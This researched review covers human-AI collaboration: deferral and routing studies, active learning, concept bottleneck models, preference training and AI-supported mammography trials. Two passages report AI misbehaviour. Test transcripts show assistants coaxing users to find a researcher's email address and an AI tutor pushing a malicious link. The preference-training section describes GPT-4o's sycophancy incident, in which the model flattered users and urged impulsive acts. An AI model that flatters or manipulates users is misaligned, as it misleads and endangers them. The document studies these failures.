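GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged the confidence it reported when it gave that answer. They also collected three to five answers per item from 420 people recruited online, who rated their confidence and could search the web.

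The researchers dropped one source of short factual questions from the routing test because the model scored 98.3% on it, which left little to improve. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, then tested both on the other 952. The simplest rule used the person's answer whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. Other rules also used the person's confidence.

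The model alone was right on 68.9% of test items, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, better than the model alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result doesn't establish that routing helped.

The possible gain was limited because the model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. A perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules Xu and colleagues tested achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain, and kept the model's answer on roughly 93% to 99% of items.

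Xu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the confidence scores, and the results on the three sets of deception transcripts support this. None of the 39 confidence measures they tried separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Still, in one set, people noticed an assistant coaxing users to find a researcher's email address, which the model missed, while the model caught suspicious links that people missed. Routing cases by type of threat might have worked where routing by confidence failed, although the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

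On the other sources, low confidence did identify items the model often got wrong, but people often got them wrong too. Xu and colleagues selected the items with the lowest confidence from each source, 122 of them in the test portion. The model's accuracy on these was 37.7%, compared with 68.9% overall, and the human majority scored 35.2%. Sending all these items to people would therefore not have improved accuracy.

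### Helping people with the deferred cases

Xu and colleagues then tried two ways to help people with the low-confidence items. In "top-2 assistance", participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In "subtask delegation", the model split each item into smaller questions, answered them, and passed any answered with less than 80% confidence to a person. It then combined the answers. On average, it produced about nine smaller questions per item and passed a fifth of them to people.

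The table gives the accuracy on the 122 test items:

| Arrangement | Individual answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| People with the model's top two answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| Model alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Showing people the model's top two suggestions raised their individual accuracy by almost 10 points, but only to about the model's own level. Most of the gain came from accepting its correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model had answered correctly. On items it had answered wrongly, the 5.3-point rise was not statistically significant, and participants adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases.

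The paper's introduction states that both methods raised human accuracy on these items, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell slightly with subtask delegation. The method did raise majority accuracy from 45% to 55% on some factual questions that required several separate searches. It also raised accuracy on the story questions from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model passed almost none of those subtasks to people, so human input can't explain the gain.

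Subtask delegation gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception items. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so participants could not correct the mistake.

Routing with either kind of help barely changed accuracy on the full test set, which was 69.3% with top-2 assistance and 69.2% with subtask delegation. On the low-confidence items alone, all the routed combinations did better than the model in a statistical analysis of individual answers, but the same analysis of majority votes found no significant difference.

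The participants were not specialists, and scientists might have done much better on the graduate-level questions, where the human majority scored 44.3% and the model 68.2%. The researchers also tested only one small model. A stronger model might make fewer errors for people to correct, or its confidence might be a better guide to where those errors are.

### A test where routing worked

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer gain on a single task. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one. 475 people recruited online judged the same sentences without its help.

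The researchers used human majority votes for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's judgements for the rest. The combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the human majority. The 1.6-point gain over the AI was statistically significant, so this is a case of synergy.

The two studies differ most on the low-confidence cases:

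| | Fact-checking (Jain) | Mixed questions (Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,918 | 952 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Routed combination | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on low-confidence items | 60.5% of 280 | 37.7% of 122 |
| Human majority on low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |

The gain from routing equals the share of cases deferred multiplied by the person's lead over the system on those cases. For the fact-checkers, that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. For the mixed questions, people had no lead on the low-confidence items as a whole, so deferring all of them would bring no gain.

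Both studies recruited non-specialists online, so a lack of expertise cannot by itself explain the difference. The type of task may matter more. Someone without special training can look for evidence about a factual sentence, but doing so is less useful for a problem in organic chemistry. The fact-checker's confidence also tracked its accuracy fairly well on the one task it was built for. GPT-5-mini's confidence was used across very different tasks, and was unreliable on the deception transcripts.

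Some of the difference may come from how the researchers chose their thresholds. Jain and colleagues picked one of the values that gave the highest accuracy on the same sentences they used to report the result, which can inflate it. Xu and colleagues chose theirs on separate items. However, a range of thresholds below 74% gave better results than the AI alone in the fact-checking study, so its result does not depend on one particular value.

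Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of assistance on the deferred sentences. The only one that significantly improved accuracy showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. With this help, the raters' majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The routed combination then reached 91.3% accuracy, 3.6 points above the AI alone. More than half of that improvement therefore depended on giving people better evidence.

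Showing raters only quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the others. Showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The quotations stopped helping as the raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%, but showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than working without help. A system designed around the raters' abilities in the first round would have kept giving them help they no longer needed.

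### Information that the router cannot see

People are most useful when they have information that the model lacks, but this also makes it harder to decide when to ask them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the system assigning cases needs an estimate of the person's accuracy that is calibrated finely enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. If the estimate is right only on average, the system can still give every case to whichever of the two is worse at it.

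Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of skin photo. A doctor is right 95% of the time if she knows the patient's history and 55% if she doesn't, and she knows it for half of the patients. Her average is 75%, so a router that uses only the photos would give every case to the model, and the system would be right 80% of the time. If the router also had data on which patients' histories she knew, it would send her those cases and give the rest to the model, for an accuracy of 87.5%. A note in the record that says whether she has treated the patient before might make this possible.

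Modelling the doctor more closely helps only up to a point. A router that could predict her judgement in detail would already contain much of her knowledge, and Nalisnick and colleagues point out that her involvement might then be unnecessary.

A system can also combine the person's answer with the model's prediction instead of choosing between them. The result then draws on any extra information the person has, and the system doesn't need a router to predict in advance whether she has any. But she has to review every case, so the method doesn't save the labour that deferral is meant to save.

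Combining a system's answer with a person's can also count the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues combined a neural network's predictions with labels from people who had seen the same photos, using a standard method that assumes the two make independent errors. They varied the network's calibration, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combined result. But in a test on skin images, better calibration helped when a simulated person saw only information the network lacked: the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

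Better calibration does not always help people who see a model's confidence and then decide for themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. A developer who improves a model's calibration still has to test whether the people working with it make better decisions. Later sections cover such tests in mammography, where some programs defer uncertain scans to radiologists, and in moderation, where disagreement between labellers can signal that a case should be escalated.

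## Does repeated human correction make a model more accurate and easier to check?

Developers can also retrain a model on the answers that reviewers give to deferred cases. In experiments on images of cells and galaxies, this brought models close to the judgement of the people who labelled the images, with far fewer labels than ordinary training. The models became more accurate only if those people were right, which the experiments mostly did not test. The evidence that correction makes a model easier to check is more mixed.

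### How the loop works

The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, or starts with one already trained on similar data.
2. The model predicts answers for examples that nobody has labelled.
3. A person or a selection rule picks some of these examples, and people label them or correct the model's answers.
4. The developer retrains the model on all the labels collected so far and returns to step 2.

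*Cellpose 2.0* (Pachitariu and Stringer, 2022) adds repeated human correction to a program that outlines cells in microscope images. A biologist runs the program on an image and draws any cells it missed or outlined wrongly. She then retrains the model, which takes less than a minute on a basic graphics card, and runs it on the next image.

In a test on breast tissue, the person making the corrections had to draw 82 cells in the first image and 32 in the second. They drew 167 outlines by hand across five images, compared with 663 when they outlined every cell in those images without the program's help. In a test on a different type of cell, the person drew 52 of the 127 cells in the first image but only 18 of the 293 in the fifth. In both tests, one or two hours of work were enough to get close to the maximum accuracy.

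The program's earlier training on 540 varied images explains part of the saving. Pachitariu and Stringer scored models by dividing the number of correct outlines by the total of correct, extra and missed ones. On one breast tissue image, the program scored 0.36 with no further training. It scored 0.68 after training on four small images that other people had labelled, and 0.76 with either 16 images or all 524.

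The person who corrected the models also drew the outlines used to test them, on three images of each type, so a high score means the model learned that person's way of outlining cells. Even with the same instructions, other people outline cells differently. Some outline a nucleus when the rest of the cell is invisible and others skip it, and Pachitariu and Stringer regard both as valid styles. By the later images, the model's remaining mistakes had become "more subjective" and often came from unclear parts of the image, but the annotator kept correcting them to match their own style. This is useful for a biologist who wants consistent measurements, but it means one person's preference decides the ambiguous cases.

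### Choosing what people label

Cellpose users correct one image after another. The simplest rule in active learning instead picks the items with the least certain predictions, because labeling those should improve the model more than labeling another easy example.

This rule wastes labels when the item itself is ambiguous. If moderators split evenly on a certain kind of post, a well-trained model should assign each answer a probability of 50%. Labeling more of these posts won't change that, so the rule will keep selecting them.

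Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, used a rule designed to avoid this. Volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project answer questions about galaxy images, such as whether a bar of stars crosses the centre. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of volunteers who would give each answer, so the network could learn from split votes. They then made many versions of the network by switching off random parts of it, and compared the versions' predictions.

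Their rule, called BALD, scores each image by how much a label should teach the model:

score = *H*(average prediction) − average *H*(each version's prediction).

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question it is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose that for each of two galaxies, the network's versions predict, on average, a 50% chance that a volunteer will report a bar. For the first galaxy, every version predicts 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each version's, so the score is 0. For the second, half the versions predict 95% and half predict 5%. The average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's has only 0.29, so the score is 0.71. A label for the second galaxy would show which versions are wrong, whereas every version already predicts that volunteers will split evenly on the first.

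The rule can still fail if the versions confidently give contradictory answers about an image that no volunteer can judge. In the test on bars, though, it favoured closer galaxies, whose images are sharper and less ambiguous. This suggests that it avoided some unanswerable images but also gave the model less training on blurred ones.

Walmsley and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation, using votes that volunteers had already cast. They compared it with choosing galaxies at random, and report the point in training where the rule saved the most labels:

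| Question | Labelled galaxies at the start | Added by the rule | Added at random for the same error | Saving on added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the galaxy smooth? | 256 | 256 | 640 | 60% |
| Does it have a bar? | 512 | 1,280 | 2,048 | 38% |

The savings fall to 43% and 30% if the galaxies labelled at the start are included. The rule beat random choice in every run, but its advantage disappeared after about 3,000 galaxies for the first question and 6,000 for the second. Walmsley and colleagues suspect their fairly small network could not learn any more by then.

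A saving of this size matters to a project with few volunteers. An earlier round of Galaxy Zoo took 14 months and about 60 million answers to classify 304,122 galaxies. Walmsley and colleagues estimate that volunteers could label 10,000 galaxies, enough to train their models fully, in about 13 days, and the models would then classify the rest. But these tests measure error as the distance from the volunteers' vote, so a model could score perfectly and still repeat a mistake that most volunteers make.

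### When the model draws first

Medical researchers have used the loop on a larger scale. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) describes how radiologists helped build AbdomenAtlas 1.1, a collection of 9,262 CT scans with outlines of 25 anatomical structures and seven types of tumour. An AI drew the outlines. Six junior radiologists revised them under the supervision of four senior ones, concentrating on the most important scans and regions. The developers then retrained the AI on the revisions, and the cycle continued until the radiologists no longer needed to make major changes.

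The method lets a small team cover many scans. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) describes an earlier version of the collection, which had 5,195 scans with nine organs outlined. *nnInteractive* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Qu and colleagues that, according to its title, covered 8,000 scans in three weeks, or about 380 a day.

Radiologists may stop making major changes because the outlines are accurate, or because they have come to accept the AI's version. *WORD* (2021), which presents another collection of abdominal scans, warns that an AI's first outline can influence the person revising it, especially where an organ's border has low contrast. Its developers therefore had people draw every outline from scratch. A test of AbdomenAtlas could avoid this influence by comparing its outlines with ones that other radiologists drew without seeing AbdomenAtlas's.

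Newer general models have reduced the need for correction, at least for cells. Several build on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general program for outlining objects in images. In 2026, *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data* compared three of them, including Cellpose-SAM, with an older Cellpose model on fluorescence images of cultured cells. The three newer models outlined whole cells accurately, while the older one often outlined little more than the nucleus. *CellSAM* reports that a single model performs at human level on mammalian cells, yeast and bacteria.

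People still correct these models when the images are unusual or when a laboratory wants cells outlined in its own style. CellSAM can improve with a few examples, and *CSRefiner*, from January 2026, presents a tool for retraining cell models, including Cellpose-SAM, on small sets of images. The saving of 496 outlines in the 2022 breast tissue test is a poor guide to what a laboratory would save by correcting a current model, because current models may make fewer mistakes to begin with.

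### Correcting the reasons for an answer

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, and correcting its answers will not reveal this. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes an example involving images of sugar beet leaves. The researchers infected some plants with a fungus that causes leaf spot, cut small discs from the leaves and placed them on agar, a nutrient gel. A neural network then had to distinguish infected discs from healthy ones.

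The network was right 99% of the time on images that recorded many wavelengths of light. This seemed suspicious, since only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. The researchers made heat maps of the areas that most affected each prediction. For infected discs, the network had relied on the agar, which reflected light differently under infected and healthy leaves. Fields have no agar, so the network would have lost its main clue there.

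A plant scientist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers turned her rule into a mask for each image that separated leaf from background, and retrained the network with an extra penalty:

total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + λ × (influence of the background)².

The background's influence is how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the network's signals from the background, and λ sets how much weight training gives this influence relative to getting the right answer. After retraining, the heat maps showed that the network used only the leaf, and often the disease spots themselves.

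After correction, the network's accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95%. Those images had the same flaw as the training images, so the original network could still use the agar to get the right answer. The researchers had no test images without the flaw, so they replaced the background of the existing ones with average values. With averages taken from whole images, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. With averages taken only from the background areas, the original scored 81% and the corrected one 87%.

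The scientist contributed the fact that the disease is in the leaf, which was missing from the labels. One rule covered every image, so the correction took little effort. A model that had learned a different bad clue for each disease would be much harder to correct, as would one that used clues whose relevance experts dispute. The method also did not completely stop the network from using the background in ordinary colour photos.

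Schramowski and colleagues also describe a correction that needs no access to a model's inner workings. The developer copies an image, changes the irrelevant part and keeps the label, so that the irrelevant part no longer predicts the answer. The researchers tested this on photos of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner. Adding one altered copy of each training photo raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The researchers simulated the human corrections and assumed that these were always right.

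### Editing a finding and watching the answer change

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposed models whose intermediate steps people can check and change. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, called concepts, from an image, and then bases its answer only on those findings. If a radiologist thinks a bone spur the model reported is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and see the new answer.

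Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays with a model that first predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the extra step did not reduce accuracy. Replacing two of the predicted findings with the true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

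The researchers made these corrections using the true values in the dataset, which a radiologist had recorded earlier, rather than having a radiologist correct the model during the test. They therefore assumed a person who always notices the finding and always gets it right. They said careful human studies were needed to show whether a radiologist working with such a model would do better than either one alone.

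The names of the findings can also be misleading. Koh and colleagues trained one version mainly to get the grade right, with less weight on the findings. Replacing its findings with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, because its values for the findings did not match their labels well. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: present" could therefore be checking a value that depends on some other part of the X-ray.

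Many studies still test human correction by simulating it. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses a written description of the image as the intermediate step, reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. For each image, the researchers added a concept typical of the correct class, which a person could do reliably only if she already knew the answer.

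### Do editable findings help people catch errors?

Tests with people have produced smaller gains. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin conditions from ten photos each. The model alone was right on 70% of the photos. Seven of the 12 participants made 93 edits to the model's findings, and 14 of those edits changed its diagnosis. The researchers also had 104 other people play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. They conclude that concept models brought people's choices closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy, and that people's trust in the model was sometimes misplaced.

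All 12 clinicians could see and edit the findings, so their results can't show what difference this made. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports larger studies that included the missing comparisons. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow in photos. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly, and received no feedback. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw six findings behind it, and some could also edit those findings.

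| Help given | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and findings | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable findings | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

In both studies, people who saw the findings did significantly better than people without help, which counts as augmentation. They also scored two or three points higher than the model, but the studies statistically compared only groups of people, so they don't establish synergy. Seeing or editing the findings did not significantly improve overall results compared with seeing the model's answer alone.

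The findings did help people catch the model's mistakes on emails. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the findings. Being able to edit didn't help further. People were right on 82% of the emails where they made an edit and 83% of those where they didn't.

On sparrows, the statistically significant gains over unaided people came from items the model had classified correctly. The reported averages imply that unaided people were right on roughly 70% of the sparrows the model got wrong. People with editable findings were right on 60% of them, though the difference was not statistically significant. Editable findings may therefore have made people more accurate overall without making them better at spotting the model's errors.

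About a third of the people who could edit the findings never did. Excluding them raises accuracy with editable findings on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. But those who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding the non-editors in the email study made no such difference. They suggest that editing works best when people find the task hard and can easily check the findings. It is easier to check whether a sparrow has a streak on its chest than whether an email creates "time pressure".

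In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the model's wrong findings but only 5% of its correct ones. They still left two-thirds of the wrong findings unchanged, whereas Koh and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a person corrects every finding she checks.

### Training on what people prefer

Many questions put to a chatbot have no single right answer to train on, so developers also train on people's preferences. They typically show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. A common formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

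*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that answers with high scores become more likely.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one. The formula then scores the flattering answer 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained only to maximize that score would do best by flattering everyone, including the 40% who preferred bluntness. Developers therefore combine several signals and limit how much training can change the model.

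Preference training can make a model better at giving answers that raters like, but raters may like a wrong answer. Someone who asks whether a mole is harmless may give a thumbs-up to a reassuring reply long before a biopsy shows that it was wrong. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the reply with the biopsy result, which the rater did not have.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

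One of the changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that a blunt, correct answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while an agreeable, wrong one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the correct answer scores higher overall, by 0.95 to 0.62. If its weight falls to 40%, the agreeable answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70.

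The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed, so user ratings were one likely cause among several. It also noted that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong.

Before OpenAI released the update, a small trial suggested that users liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, and their results looked good. The company went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

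The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It said it would add tests for flattery and block future releases over testers' concerns about behaviour, even when trials with users looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may reduce the reward for replies that please people only briefly, but a person can stay satisfied with a wrong answer until something exposes the mistake.

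## Does pairing radiologists with AI find more disease?

In breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists working without it, both in a randomised trial in Sweden and a larger observational study in Germany. But in an experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions. The screening programmes used AI mainly to direct radiologists' attention, while in the chest X-ray experiment they had to combine its predictions with their own judgement.

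### The MASAI trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a screening service could use AI to choose which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images.

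According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines them with the detection rates from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites:

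| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The widely reported 29% rise in detection comes from the first row. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

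Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Even with 93 interval cancers, as in the other group, instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

That matters because screening can find cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The European panel argues that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity did not rise for in-situ cancers, the early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue (90.7% with AI, 91.8% without). A clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence of benefit, because screening failed to find these cancers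 in time.

### Why the 12% reduction is not established

The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group, with about 53,000 women in each. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the difference as 12%, and the trade press repeated that figure.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 between the two interval cancer rates (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

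The trial was designed only to test whether AI-supported screening was unacceptably worse than double reading. The researchers set the limit at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, so AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if the top of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was below 1.20. It was 1.18. An 18% higher rate would mean about 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

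Non-inferiority is still a useful result when a service needs only a little over half the readings to achieve it. In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial "was not powered to show superiority".

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 versus 89), large (38 versus 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and the categories overlap, so the three differences are not independent evidence. The trial tested only one AI program, with one make of mammography equipment, in one round of screening at four Swedish sites.

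### What the radiologists added to the AI

MASAI's results support directing radiologists' attention by risk. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't measure what the radiologists added to the AI. It also doesn't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

The radiologists did much more than confirm the AI's top scores. About 10% of women had a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.2% of the AI group for further tests in the interim analysis of 80,033 women that *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Even if every recalled woman had a score of 10, radiologists cleared nearly four in five women with that score. An AI with a stricter threshold might have cleared the same women, but we can't tell from the trial.

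The retrospective study of Transpara's versions gives some idea of how the program would perform without radiologists. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. A service that recalled everyone with a score of 10 would have missed about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists found. It would also have recalled many women whose cancers radiologists missed, but it would have recalled several times as many healthy women as radiologists did.

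*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares AI with radiologists. Researchers ran Google's program on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. Its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the radiologist, which means about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

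The researchers compared the program with one radiologist, but British women normally get the combined judgement of two or more. They also ran the program at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the images or patients differed too much from the earlier data. A program that beats a radiologist on archived scans can therefore have the wrong threshold at first in a new clinic.

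*ESR Essentials* adds another reason for caution. AI programs scored better than radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists work through a test set, but performed similarly when compared with the readings radiologists had made in actual screening.

More direct evidence may come from MASAI itself. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team is running the AI on the control group's images. This should show whether AI support reduces false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones.

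### PRAIM: an AI that is silent when unsure

Germany also uses two radiologists per mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists could use a program called Vara MG, which sorts examinations into three groups:

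- It tags the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as normal in the radiologist's worklist.
- For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist judges such a scan unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the worrying area and asks her to reconsider.
- On the rest it gives no opinion.

This is a form of deferral, although radiologists still read every scan. In an earlier retrospective analysis by Leibig and colleagues, the same general approach did better than either the AI or radiologists alone.

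PRAIM was prospective, meaning that the AI's output could affect the care of the women in the study. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the AI group, the safety net alerted radiologists to a disagreement with the AI 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct.

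Radiologists found much less disease when they disagreed with the AI in the other direction. Of the examinations the AI tagged as normal, they sent 8,032 for further discussion, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with 7 in the AI group as a whole.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The control group therefore received a larger share of the suspicious scans.

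To correct for this, the researchers weighted the examinations so that the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and AI predictions. This made a large difference. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and recalls were more common with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The corrected result passed several checks, including one in which a made-up intervention showed almost no effect, but it still depends on the correction being adequate, which a randomised trial's result wouldn't.

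The extra cancers also differ from those in MASAI. About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Data on interval cancers would help to show whether the extra detection benefits women, but they require two to three years of follow-up.

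### CoDoC: learning when to defer

Vara's designers set its thresholds so that it would tag about 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net on 1.5%. Google's CoDoC system instead learns when to rely on an existing AI program and when to defer to a clinician. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDoC as a response to the gap between an AI's performance in testing and its effect in a clinic.

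CoDoC uses the AI program's confidence scores to apply the deferral rule described earlier, which weighs the program's likely errors against the clinician's. In one scenario based on a large set of British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%, according to Google DeepMind (2023). DailyAI's *Google develops system to enhance the accuracy of AI medical diagnostics* (2023) reports a 66% reduction in workload.

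The CoDoC test was retrospective, so its choices did not affect any woman's care, and Google DeepMind itself describes the medical settings as hypothetical. PRAIM's reported gains were smaller, but they reflect how radiologists responded to real alerts, half of which they rejected.

Researchers have since tried similar designs on other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes one for staging liver scarring, where radiologists were better than the model at recognising cirrhosis but worse at recognising early disease. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

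### Leaving normal scans unread

If an AI can identify normal scans reliably, a screening service could report them without a radiologist. Older estimates of how much work this would save vary widely. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites a review that found AI programs could correctly identify between 17% and 91% of normal mammograms.

Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to model a service in which nobody read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. They counted the 20 cancers that radiologists had found among those scans as missed. The modelled detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's. The recall rate was 15.0% lower, because radiologists had recalled many healthy women based on those scans and the model removed those recalls.

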